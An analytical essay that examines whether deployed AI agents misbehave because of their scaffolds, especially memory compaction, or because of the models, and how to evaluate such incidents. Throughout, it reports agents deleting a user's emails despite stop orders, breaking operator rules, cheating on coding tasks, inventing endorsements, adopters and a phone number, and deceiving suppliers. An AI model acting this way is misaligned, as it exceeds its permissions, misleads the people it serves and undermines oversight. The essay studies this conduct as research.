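The real and simulated shops gave their agents different memory and tools as well as different customers, so some of the misconduct may come from the scaffold. One could go further and argue that the model is hardly to blame and that incidents in the field reveal little about it, because an agent's misbehavior depends on what its memory keeps, and better tools and procedures reduce it.

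Both premises have good evidence behind them, but the conclusion is much weaker, partly because the model usually writes its own memory. If the conclusion were right, someone choosing between models could ignore most of what happened in the AI Village and Project Vend.

### What successive summaries lose

Suppose an agent orders snacks for an office, and its scaffold compacts its history every evening. On Monday, the agent guesses that the Oakland depot is cheaper than its usual supplier. Its manager, Priya, tells it to ask before spending more than $100. It also clicks just beside the "Submit" button on an order form, sees nothing happen and assumes that the button failed. The text it works from might then change like this:

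| Context | The guess | The rule | The misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's history | "Perhaps the Oakland depot is cheaper." | "Ask Priya before spending more than $100." | "I clicked Submit and nothing happened." |
| First summary | "Oakland depot probably cheaper." | "Check large orders with Priya." | "Submit button failed once." |
| Second summary | "Oakland depot is cheaper." | missing | "Submit button unreliable." |
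| Third summary | "Buy from Oakland depot (cheapest)." | missing | "Order form broken. Expect errors." |

On Thursday the agent spends $300 without asking Priya, and does so at the depot, which is more expensive. When the form rejects a mistyped postcode, the agent blames the form.

The agent could still look up the depot's real prices and find the typing error by checking what it entered, though its notes give it little reason to do either. It cannot rediscover the rule, because nothing in its context indicates that one existed.

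Kozobarich reports that the Village's agents often catch mistakes about their own actions within a session by checking their action logs. But after an agent's memory has been summarized enough times, only the conclusion is left. As Claude Opus 4.5 described it, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

### A guess that loses its "perhaps"

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into stored facts for agents. Early in each test session, somebody mentioned that Alice was an administrator, and the conversation then moved on. By the time of the test, Alice had only viewer access. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide which of her requests to grant.

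When the session included the news that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their records and the agent made no unauthorized grants. When she had lost it outside the session, both products stored her promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These errors occurred without any attack on the system, because the remark about her promotion was out of date and nothing in the stored version indicated that.

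Kwon also put different wordings of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. When the prompt stated that Alice's clearance was "admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of requests, a figure determined by the mix of requests. When it called her "probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none, Llama granted 24%, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen each granted 40%. However, most models treated "reportedly" like a statement of fact.

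Removing a "probably" can therefore change what an agent does, which is consistent with the scaffold argument. But the models also behaved differently from one another when the "probably" was left in. The cases were artificial, and each decision depended entirely on one remembered fact. When Kwon added a staff directory with Alice's real access level, none of the three models tested granted access wrongly.

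### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She had told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway, and labeled one command "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

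Yue says the agent lost her instruction because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, testing on it could not have exposed the problem.

Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her rather than stating it as fact. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected the cause was instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue answered that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something.

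A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. The published exchange doesn't show whether the model read them and disobeyed, or whether the scaffold held them back until the agent had finished its current run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. Once the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

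The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. The researchers then reused the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. This time the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30.

The missing rule therefore accounts for more than half of the deletions. In the other 13 sessions, the agent had the rule in its latest message and still deleted emails. The summaries may also have contributed, because at least one of them had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. An agent that reads such a summary alongside the rule has two conflicting instructions, though it should still ask before doing something that is hard to undo.

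### Which rules disappear

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine simulated tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. No agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After a single compaction, which replaced earlier context with a summary, agents broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, agents broke 40% of the rules missing from the summary and none of the rules it included.

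Forgetting a rule mattered most when the rule was particular to one company, such as a $100 spending limit. Compaction increased violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against acts that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. Training can make up for a forgotten rule only if the model would have followed it without being told, so it can't replace a spending limit that existed only in the operator's instructions.

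*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

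Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating: no copying the reference program, no internet access and no reusing the original in disguise. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, although the scaffold's instructions were to keep the user's constraints. But the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary, while all three rules were still in view, so memory loss can't explain why they started.

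### Who writes the summary

Chen's most useful experiment separated the model that wrote the summary from the model that acted on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke a company rule, with 15 runs for each pair:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting | GLM-5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
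| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Which model wrote the summary made the biggest difference. GLM broke few rules when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke them in more than half of runs when it worked from a summary by either of the other two models. It did well with its own summaries mostly because they included the rules.

This supports the claim that misbehavior depends on memory, but it weakens the case that the model is not to blame. In most scaffolds the acting model also writes the summary, so choosing what to keep in memory is part of the model's behavior. Even when all the agents worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in almost every run and Claude in a third of them.

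Salle and colleagues found that models in the same scaffold differed widely in how many of the three rules against cheating their summaries kept, even though all the models received the same request to preserve constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73 of the three rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51. Part of this gap may come from how often each model compacted its context, because a later summary starts from one that has already lost rules.

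The scaffold's designer also has a lot of influence over how many rules survive summarization. Wang and colleagues found that the wording of the summary request changed how many were kept, and that summaries of shorter histories lost fewer rules. They also had a small model copy users' rules into a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

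### Gemini's expectation of bugs

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a log of supposed system bugs, a real case of an early misreading becoming an expectation. AI Village leaves open whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same belief or whether the belief depended on this instance's early bad luck.

Gemini also despaired outside the Village, and in 2026 it went back to blaming bugs while the correction was still in its memory. This suggests that the notes were not the only cause, though they may well have prolonged the problem.

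Swapping memory files would help settle this. The Village could give the same merchandise task to two fresh copies of Gemini, one with the old list of bugs and one with an empty file, and to a different model with the list. If the Gemini with the empty file still blamed the website for its misclicks, the list did not create the habit. If the other model read the list and still checked where it was clicking, Gemini's response to the notes would be a larger part of the problem than the notes themselves.

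### Better tools at Anthropic's shop

In the shop's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius customer-management software and made purchase costs visible to it. Anthropic also wrote new prompts that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and it counts this procedure among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer such requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes became realistic.

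The visible costs and price checks give the agent information it lacked, but they don't address its leniency, because an agent can know what a metal cube cost without knowing whether a customer deserves a refund.

The shop's "CEO", Seymour Cash, was also added to the scaffold, but it helped little because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its leniency. Unlike a price check, which brings new information into the agent's context, a manager built on the same model mostly adds a second opinion with the same bias. Clothius, the merchandise agent, was more successful. Anthropic credits this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

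Cash was a badly designed part of the scaffold, which someone could cite to defend the scaffold argument, but the flaw in the design was the model's leniency.

To separate the effect of the tools from that of the newer models, Anthropic could run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. If Sonnet 3.7 stopped selling at a loss but still gave discounts to anyone who argued, the tools would have fixed its pricing but not its eagerness to please.

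### Opus 4.8 at maximum effort

Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2 at different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. Opus 4.8 did much better at high effort, the default, than at maximum effort, which Anthropic describes as spending more tokens to get better results. Even at high effort, it did worse than Opus 4.7.

At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, and its scaffold compacted the history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent remembered less. The agent also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, including one called "endgame_plan" and another called "ENDGAME_PLAN". This clutter suggests that the agent was struggling to keep track of its plans, and may also have contributed to the poor results.

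The comparison can't isolate the effect of compaction, because the amount of reasoning changed too. Reasoning can also lead an agent to a bad decision, as it did when Opus 4.8 kept its drinks overpriced for "premium positioning" after sales had stopped. Andon Labs could separate the two effects by running the agent at high effort while forcing it to compact as often as it did at maximum effort.

Salle and colleagues varied the timing of compaction directly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether the scaffold compacted early or late, but GPT-5.3-Codex's average score for reproducing research papers rose from 0.38 to about 0.60 when compaction came later. These tasks left most of the agent's work in files it could reread, so they may understate the harm from compaction to an agent running a shop, which has to remember which supplier cheated it.

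Even at high effort, Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, so the effort level doesn't explain the whole decline. In Anthropic's own safety tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the agent reads. Falling for a fraudulent supplier is a different weakness, but in both cases the agent trusts text it shouldn't.

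The scaffold argument fits Opus 4.8's profits better than its conduct. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 compacted its context more than twice as often as Opus 4.7, yet Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.7. If lost memory caused agents to lie to suppliers, Opus 4.8 should have lied more than Opus 4.7.

### What the scaffold can't explain

The Village allows the same kind of comparison in a real deployment, because its agents share one general scaffold. Only o3 regularly forgot that its placeholder data was fake, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's outreach emails were truthful while most of the Claude agents' were not. Each agent had its own notes, so their contexts differed, and Gemini sent only a few emails. But the shared scaffold can't fully explain these differences in behavior.

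The best single piece of evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.1, because Tekofsky checked its notes. On this subject, they contained only Heifer International's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim that the charity's reply counted as "social proof". The scaffold included the notes in every prompt, so Opus 4.1 had the refusal in its context when it wrote the false emails.

The scaffold contributed by allowing another agent's mistaken claim into the notes with nothing to mark it as doubtful. Tekofsky finds it understandable that Opus 4.1 at first combined the two notes. A better memory system might have recorded who made each claim and how they knew it. But Opus 4.1 itself added the claim that Heifer was "deploying globally", which appeared in neither note.

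The scaffold matters as well as the model. Yue could not have retrained the model behind her agent, but a scaffold can keep a list of her rules outside the summary. This doesn't fully prevent the problem, since the agent in the re-created case sometimes deleted emails even when the rule was visible to it. For actions that are hard to undo, restricting the tool is safer than relying on memory. If Yue's agent had been able to read and label her emails but not delete them, it could not have emptied her inbox, even if it had lost her instruction or ignored her messages.

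## What uncontrolled observations can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about deployed agents comes from events that were observed once. Claudius claimed to own a blazer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help, but nobody reran the same weeks to see whether either would happen again. AI Village calls its events "existence proofs, not controlled measurements" and warns that another run might have turned out entirely differently.

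The Heifer emails show that agents can invent a charity's endorsement without being asked to, but how often they do this, and why, is still unknown. Shapira and colleagues point out that it takes far more evidence to show that a system is robust than to show that it is vulnerable. An operator can therefore learn more from a month in which an agent misbehaves than from a month without problems.

### Why the Village's events are hard to generalize

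Each model in the Village has one instance with one history, and most episodes have no comparison run. The team made exceptions when it gave o3 a fresh memory to see whether o3 would still invent placeholder data, and when it repeated the gaming contest without the shared chat.

The conditions changed along with the models. The team closed the chat to outsiders, added agents and running hours, and rewrote the agents' guidance after several incidents. Newer models are probably the main reason that agents from late 2025 stayed on task longer, but an agent that sends no unsolicited email in January may only be following a rule that earlier agents didn't have.

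Some failures may come from the interface. The Village's agents use a general-purpose scaffold, and AI Village notes that an agent able to send email through a dedicated tool might struggle to send it by clicking around in Gmail.

People can provoke misbehavior or prevent it. Viewers urged the Village's agents to hold the election in which o3 invented votes, and o3 might never have done so if viewers had left the agents alone. Staff stepped in before the agents' false promises reached study participants, so nobody knows whether the agents would have corrected the promises themselves.

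### How much one run says about a rate

Suppose a researcher decides in advance to let an agent run a shop for one month and record whether it ever claims to be human. The agent does make that claim, and the researcher wants to know in what share of such months this would happen.

A 95% confidence interval gives the rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. With one occurrence in one run, the chance of seeing the behavior is the true rate. The usual two-sided interval leaves out rates that would produce the result less than 2.5% of the time, so it runs from 2.5% to 100%. The agent might claim to be human as rarely as one month in 40 or as often as every month.

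Now suppose the researcher runs five shops and none of the agents makes the claim. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of five clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁵. At a rate of 45%, that is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore 45%, and five clean months are compatible with an agent that misbehaves almost every other month. (This bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval would reach 52%.)

| Result | Rates compatible with it |
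|---|---|
| 1 occurrence in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 6 occurrences in 6 runs | 54% to 100% |
| 0 occurrences in 5 runs | 0% to 45% |
| 0 occurrences in 59 runs | 0% to 5% |

The second row matches Claude Opus 5, which proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its simulated Arena games. Six games are enough to conclude that collusion was common in that setting, but not that it would be common in a real shop.

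All these figures hold only if the runs are independent. Five shops that share a memory file, or five weeks of one shop, provide less information than five separate shops. The runs must also have been chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and published incidents usually were not.

### Which incidents reach the public

If a strange behavior occurs on average once in every 100 weeks that an agent works, ten agents working for ten weeks have a 63% chance of showing it at least once. If it does occur, the operators will write about it, and a reader who treats that agent's week as a single run will conclude that the weekly rate is at least 2.5%, when it is actually 1%. With more agents running, the public will hear about even rarer behavior.

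Operators also search specifically for misbehavior. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs said it monitored for "instances where an agent acts in an unintended or undesirable way". This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it produces a list of incidents, not a rate of misbehavior. Calculating a rate would also require counting the occasions when an agent could have misbehaved but didn't.

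Andon Labs has a stake in the results too. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) cites NBC News as reporting that the lab aims to demonstrate that AI can hire and manage people. Its co-founder, Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that he expects companies without human staff to undercut existing ones. Someone with that view might play down an agent's mistakes. But testing agents is also the lab's business, and a spectacular failure brings it attention. It is more likely to favour memorable successes and failures over uneventful weeks of routine sales and email.

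The AI Village publishes a newsletter and needs funding, so it has a similar reason to favor good stories. Its public logs partly remedy this, because outsiders can look up what happened on days nobody wrote about.

### Weighing the two email campaigns

Uncontrolled observations can still change how likely an explanation is. The Village's Claude agents invented adopters for their benefits tool and later for their puzzle game. One explanation is a self-serving tendency to make claims that make their work look good. Another is memory error, where an agent reads a misleading note and repeats something false in good faith. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

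Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 3 for a self-serving tendency over a memory error, which is a 25% chance if these are the only two explanations. For each new piece of evidence, the reader estimates how many times more likely it is under the first explanation than under the second, and multiplies the odds by that number.

The Heifer emails are only moderate evidence for the self-serving explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told the other agents that the charity's refusal counted as "social proof", and an agent that trusted this could honestly have written "validated". That trust less easily explains the invented 90% saving in screening time. If the emails are twice as likely with a self-serving tendency as without one, the odds of such a tendency double to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

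The puzzle-game campaign had no refusal for the agents to misread, and published accounts mention no misleading note like the one about Heifer. The agents invented teachers and healthcare organizations anyway. If that is three times as likely under a self-serving tendency, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%:

1/3 × 2 × 3 = 2

The factor of three is right only if the second campaign is independent evidence, but the same agents worked on both campaigns, and the poverty goal came first. They may have carried over notes recommending that outreach emails mention adopters. Suppose a self-serving agent would invent adopters for the game 60% of the time and an agent that only makes memory errors would do so 20% of the time, which gives the factor of three. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the notes contained this recommendation, and that with such notes the error-prone agent would also invent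 adopters 60% of the time. Its overall chance rises to 40%, the factor falls to 1.5, and the final odds are only 1 to 1. If the notes were certain to have contained the recommendation, the second campaign would add no evidence and the odds would stay at 2 to 3.

Counting each agent separately would be a worse mistake, because the agents read one another's messages. Four Claude models made false claims about Heifer, but most of the four sets of emails may go back to one misreading. A reader who doubled the odds once for each model would reach 16 to 3 before considering the game.

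The emails at the start of the game campaign were accurate, which is some evidence against a carried-over habit. A better check would be to have fresh copies of the agents, with empty memory files, promote the game. A third explanation is that models imitate the usual style of promotional emails. This possibility makes both of the other explanations somewhat less likely.

### Luna's first dismissal recommendation

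On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna, the agent managing its San Francisco store, had decided to fire an employee for repeated lateness. The lab believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which reproduces the announcement. The detailed accounts describe late arrivals, including one when the employee was working alone and opened the store 68 minutes late, though some retellings do not clearly distinguish late shifts from missed ones.

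Luna had written the attendance policy in a handbook it finished six days before the hire. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones could result in dismissal. TechFeed, summarizing an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

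Staff at Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a warning. A staff member replied that the employee had already had several formal talks, and asked Luna to consider whether the store was really the right place for this person. Petersson has conceded that this was a leading question, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* in Profile. Luna then recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

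The accounts disagree on details that affect how to interpret the case. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Alex Goryachev writes that it let every late arrival pass without a warning. Both could be partly right if Andon Labs staff held the formal talks in person, as Profile's report suggests. Luna may then not have known about the talks, and its first recommendation simply followed the handbook. TechFeed calls that recommendation a verbal warning, but IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* calls it a formal one. The Next Web names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs' own announcement names Claude Opus 4.8, and the lab is the better authority on which model it was running.

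Shorter versions left out the human involvement. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an incident database entry, says that the AI fired an employee and doesn't mention a reminder. Andon Labs was more careful, calling the case "a single event" in a passage quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). It also acknowledged that it had nudged Luna towards a decision.

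A reporter from Pirate Wires (2026) visited the store, where a colleague of the dismissed employee confirmed the firing. The colleague described his AI manager as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. Testimony from someone who neither ran the experiment nor stood to gain from it is rare, and his account fits the logs much better than the headlines about a ruthless machine do.

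### Replaying the case with seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the dismissal scenario three times with each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The lab later added GPT-4o, an older model known for flattering its users, which chose dismissal in 20% of its runs.

The replay tested whether Luna's recommendation, until then a single anecdote, was a quirk of one model or one unlucky run. The results did not support either explanation. Andon Labs' claim that most models would have done the same is a fair reading of four out of seven.

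Three runs per model are too few to draw strong conclusions about any single model. A model that recommended dismissal in all three runs could have a true rate as low as 29%, and one that never did could have a rate as high as 63%. If two models with the same true rate recommended dismissal in three of their six combined runs, all three would come from one model one time in ten. Seven models make 21 pairs, so at least one such split is unsurprising. TechFeed also reports that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently, which is plausible but only weakly supported by so few runs.

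The replays' starting point is a more basic limitation. If every model read the reminder and the leading question, the replays tested whether models agree to a dismissal once a manager has hinted at it. They did not test whether a model would notice the lateness unprompted, which Luna had failed to do. GPT-4o tends to be agreeable but did not follow the hint more often than the other models, which is some evidence that the hint alone did not determine the models' answers. Its result may instead reflect a tendency to be lenient with the employee.

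Four changes would make the replay more informative:

- Start some runs before the reminder, with one more late arrival coming in. The share of runs in which the agent looks up the handbook would measure whether it enforces its own rules.
- Give the reminder but follow it with a neutral question, such as "What do you recommend?" Fewer dismissals would mean that the hint mattered.
- Reverse the hint by asking whether the employee has had a fair chance.
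- Make the employee late for only two of the 23 shifts. A model that still recommends dismissal after the leading question is following the manager and not the record.

With 20 runs of each version, a model that never recommended dismissal would have an upper bound of 14% instead of 63%.

Andon Labs came closer to this design when Luna looked for a replacement. In 21 replays with the same seven models, every run recommended hiring an applicant whose file contained several warning signs. When the lab reminded the models of the previous employee's problems, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Only the reminder had changed, so it probably caused the extra caution. But after none of the referees could be reached and the applicant had worked a trial shift, 17 of the 21 runs still recommended hiring. The replays all used one applicant's file, so they can't show how the models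 would treat other applicants.

In July, after the dismissal, an employee at the live store announced a half-hour delay but opened 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, wrote "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue". Luna was therefore still lenient after a change of model, which suggests either that several models share this tendency or that it comes from something in the scaffold and memory passed on to each model.

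### The case for open-world evaluations

Some researchers want more of this work, done more carefully. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use the term "open-world evaluation" in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for a long, messy, real-world task that researchers study by reading an agent's logs closely instead of scoring hundreds of runs automatically. They count Anthropic's shop and the AI Village as examples. Tekofsky, a co-author, writes about the Village for its operators.

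Their main argument is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Developers can train a model on any task precise enough to score, so a high score may not carry over to real work. An agent may also score low only because it got stuck on a login page.

They tested their approach by having an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where its credentials were. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one, although it had asked for help with the credentials earlier in the same run. Apple approved the app, so a test that recorded only whether the app was published would have counted the run as a clean success.

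Field observation finds failures that nobody was looking for. For example, an agent running a snack shop claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' house, which a benchmark designer would be unlikely to test for. Field observation also finds failures where they affect people, such as a programmer who was angered or a charity that had to deny a false endorsement. It can give early warning too. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon flood the App Store with apps.

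Researchers who observe agents this way concede most of the objections to the method. Other groups can't repeat the runs exactly. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of different agents, so the results can't rank models. Logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so a reviewer may miss something important. The internet also changes, and an agent tested next year may find a description of this year's test online.

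Uncontrolled observation is better suited to studying capabilities than alignment. If an agent publishes one app, that shows it can publish apps, which is worth knowing even if it succeeds only one time in ten. For misbehavior, the rate and the cause matter much more. An operator will respond differently to an invented phone number if the agent invents one in every run, or if it did so because its instructions discouraged asking for help. Kapoor and colleagues think their instructions may have discouraged the agent from asking, since they had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests.

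Telling an agent that it is being evaluated is also a bigger problem when testing alignment than when testing capability. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, and they argue that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't apply to an agent that might behave well because someone is watching.

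Cost limits how far repetition can make up for this. Their run cost about $1,000, so the 59 clean runs needed to bring an upper bound below 5% would cost around $59,000. Almost all of that $1,000 went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, and a better scaffold could cut the cost tenfold. Even then, Apple's reviewers would have to assess 59 unneeded apps. A cheaper approach is to take an unexpected incident from real-world use and re-create it in a simulation, as Wang and colleagues did with the deleted inbox. They could run that case 100 times because no real emails were at stake.

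### What a report should record

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacks at least one important element, such as a clear statement of what it measures or a record of human help. They recommend stating the capability under test, documenting interventions, releasing logs, monitoring in real time, doing dry runs and reporting costs. For judging whether an agent is misaligned, four records matter most:

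- Full logs, including the reasoning, the memory files and the text in the context window at each step. Without them, nobody can tell whether Luna had forgotten earlier warnings or never knew about them.
- The number of runs and how the operators chose the ones they describe. This should include uneventful runs and, where possible, a count of the occasions on which the agent could have misbehaved. "One invented supplier in 400 orders" is far more useful than "the agent invented a supplier".
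- Every human intervention, with its time and exact wording. "Staff reminded Luna of its policy" and "staff asked Luna a leading question" describe the same afternoon.
- The prompts, tools and model version in use on each date. Readers of the dismissal story found two different models named for the same decision.

An agent's own account can't replace these records. When someone asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from those of the people around it, Luna answered in its post for Andon Market by describing its week, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that it said no human had approved. Those examples may be accurate, but the agent whose independence was in question chose them.

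Complete logs are easier to publish for some deployments than for others. Kapoor and colleagues could publish all of their app's logs because the run involved almost no one else. A store's logs include its employees' lateness, pay and private excuses, and Andon Labs has kept the dismissed worker's name out of the press. A practical solution for workplaces is probably to publish redacted logs and have an independent reviewer compare them with the originals.
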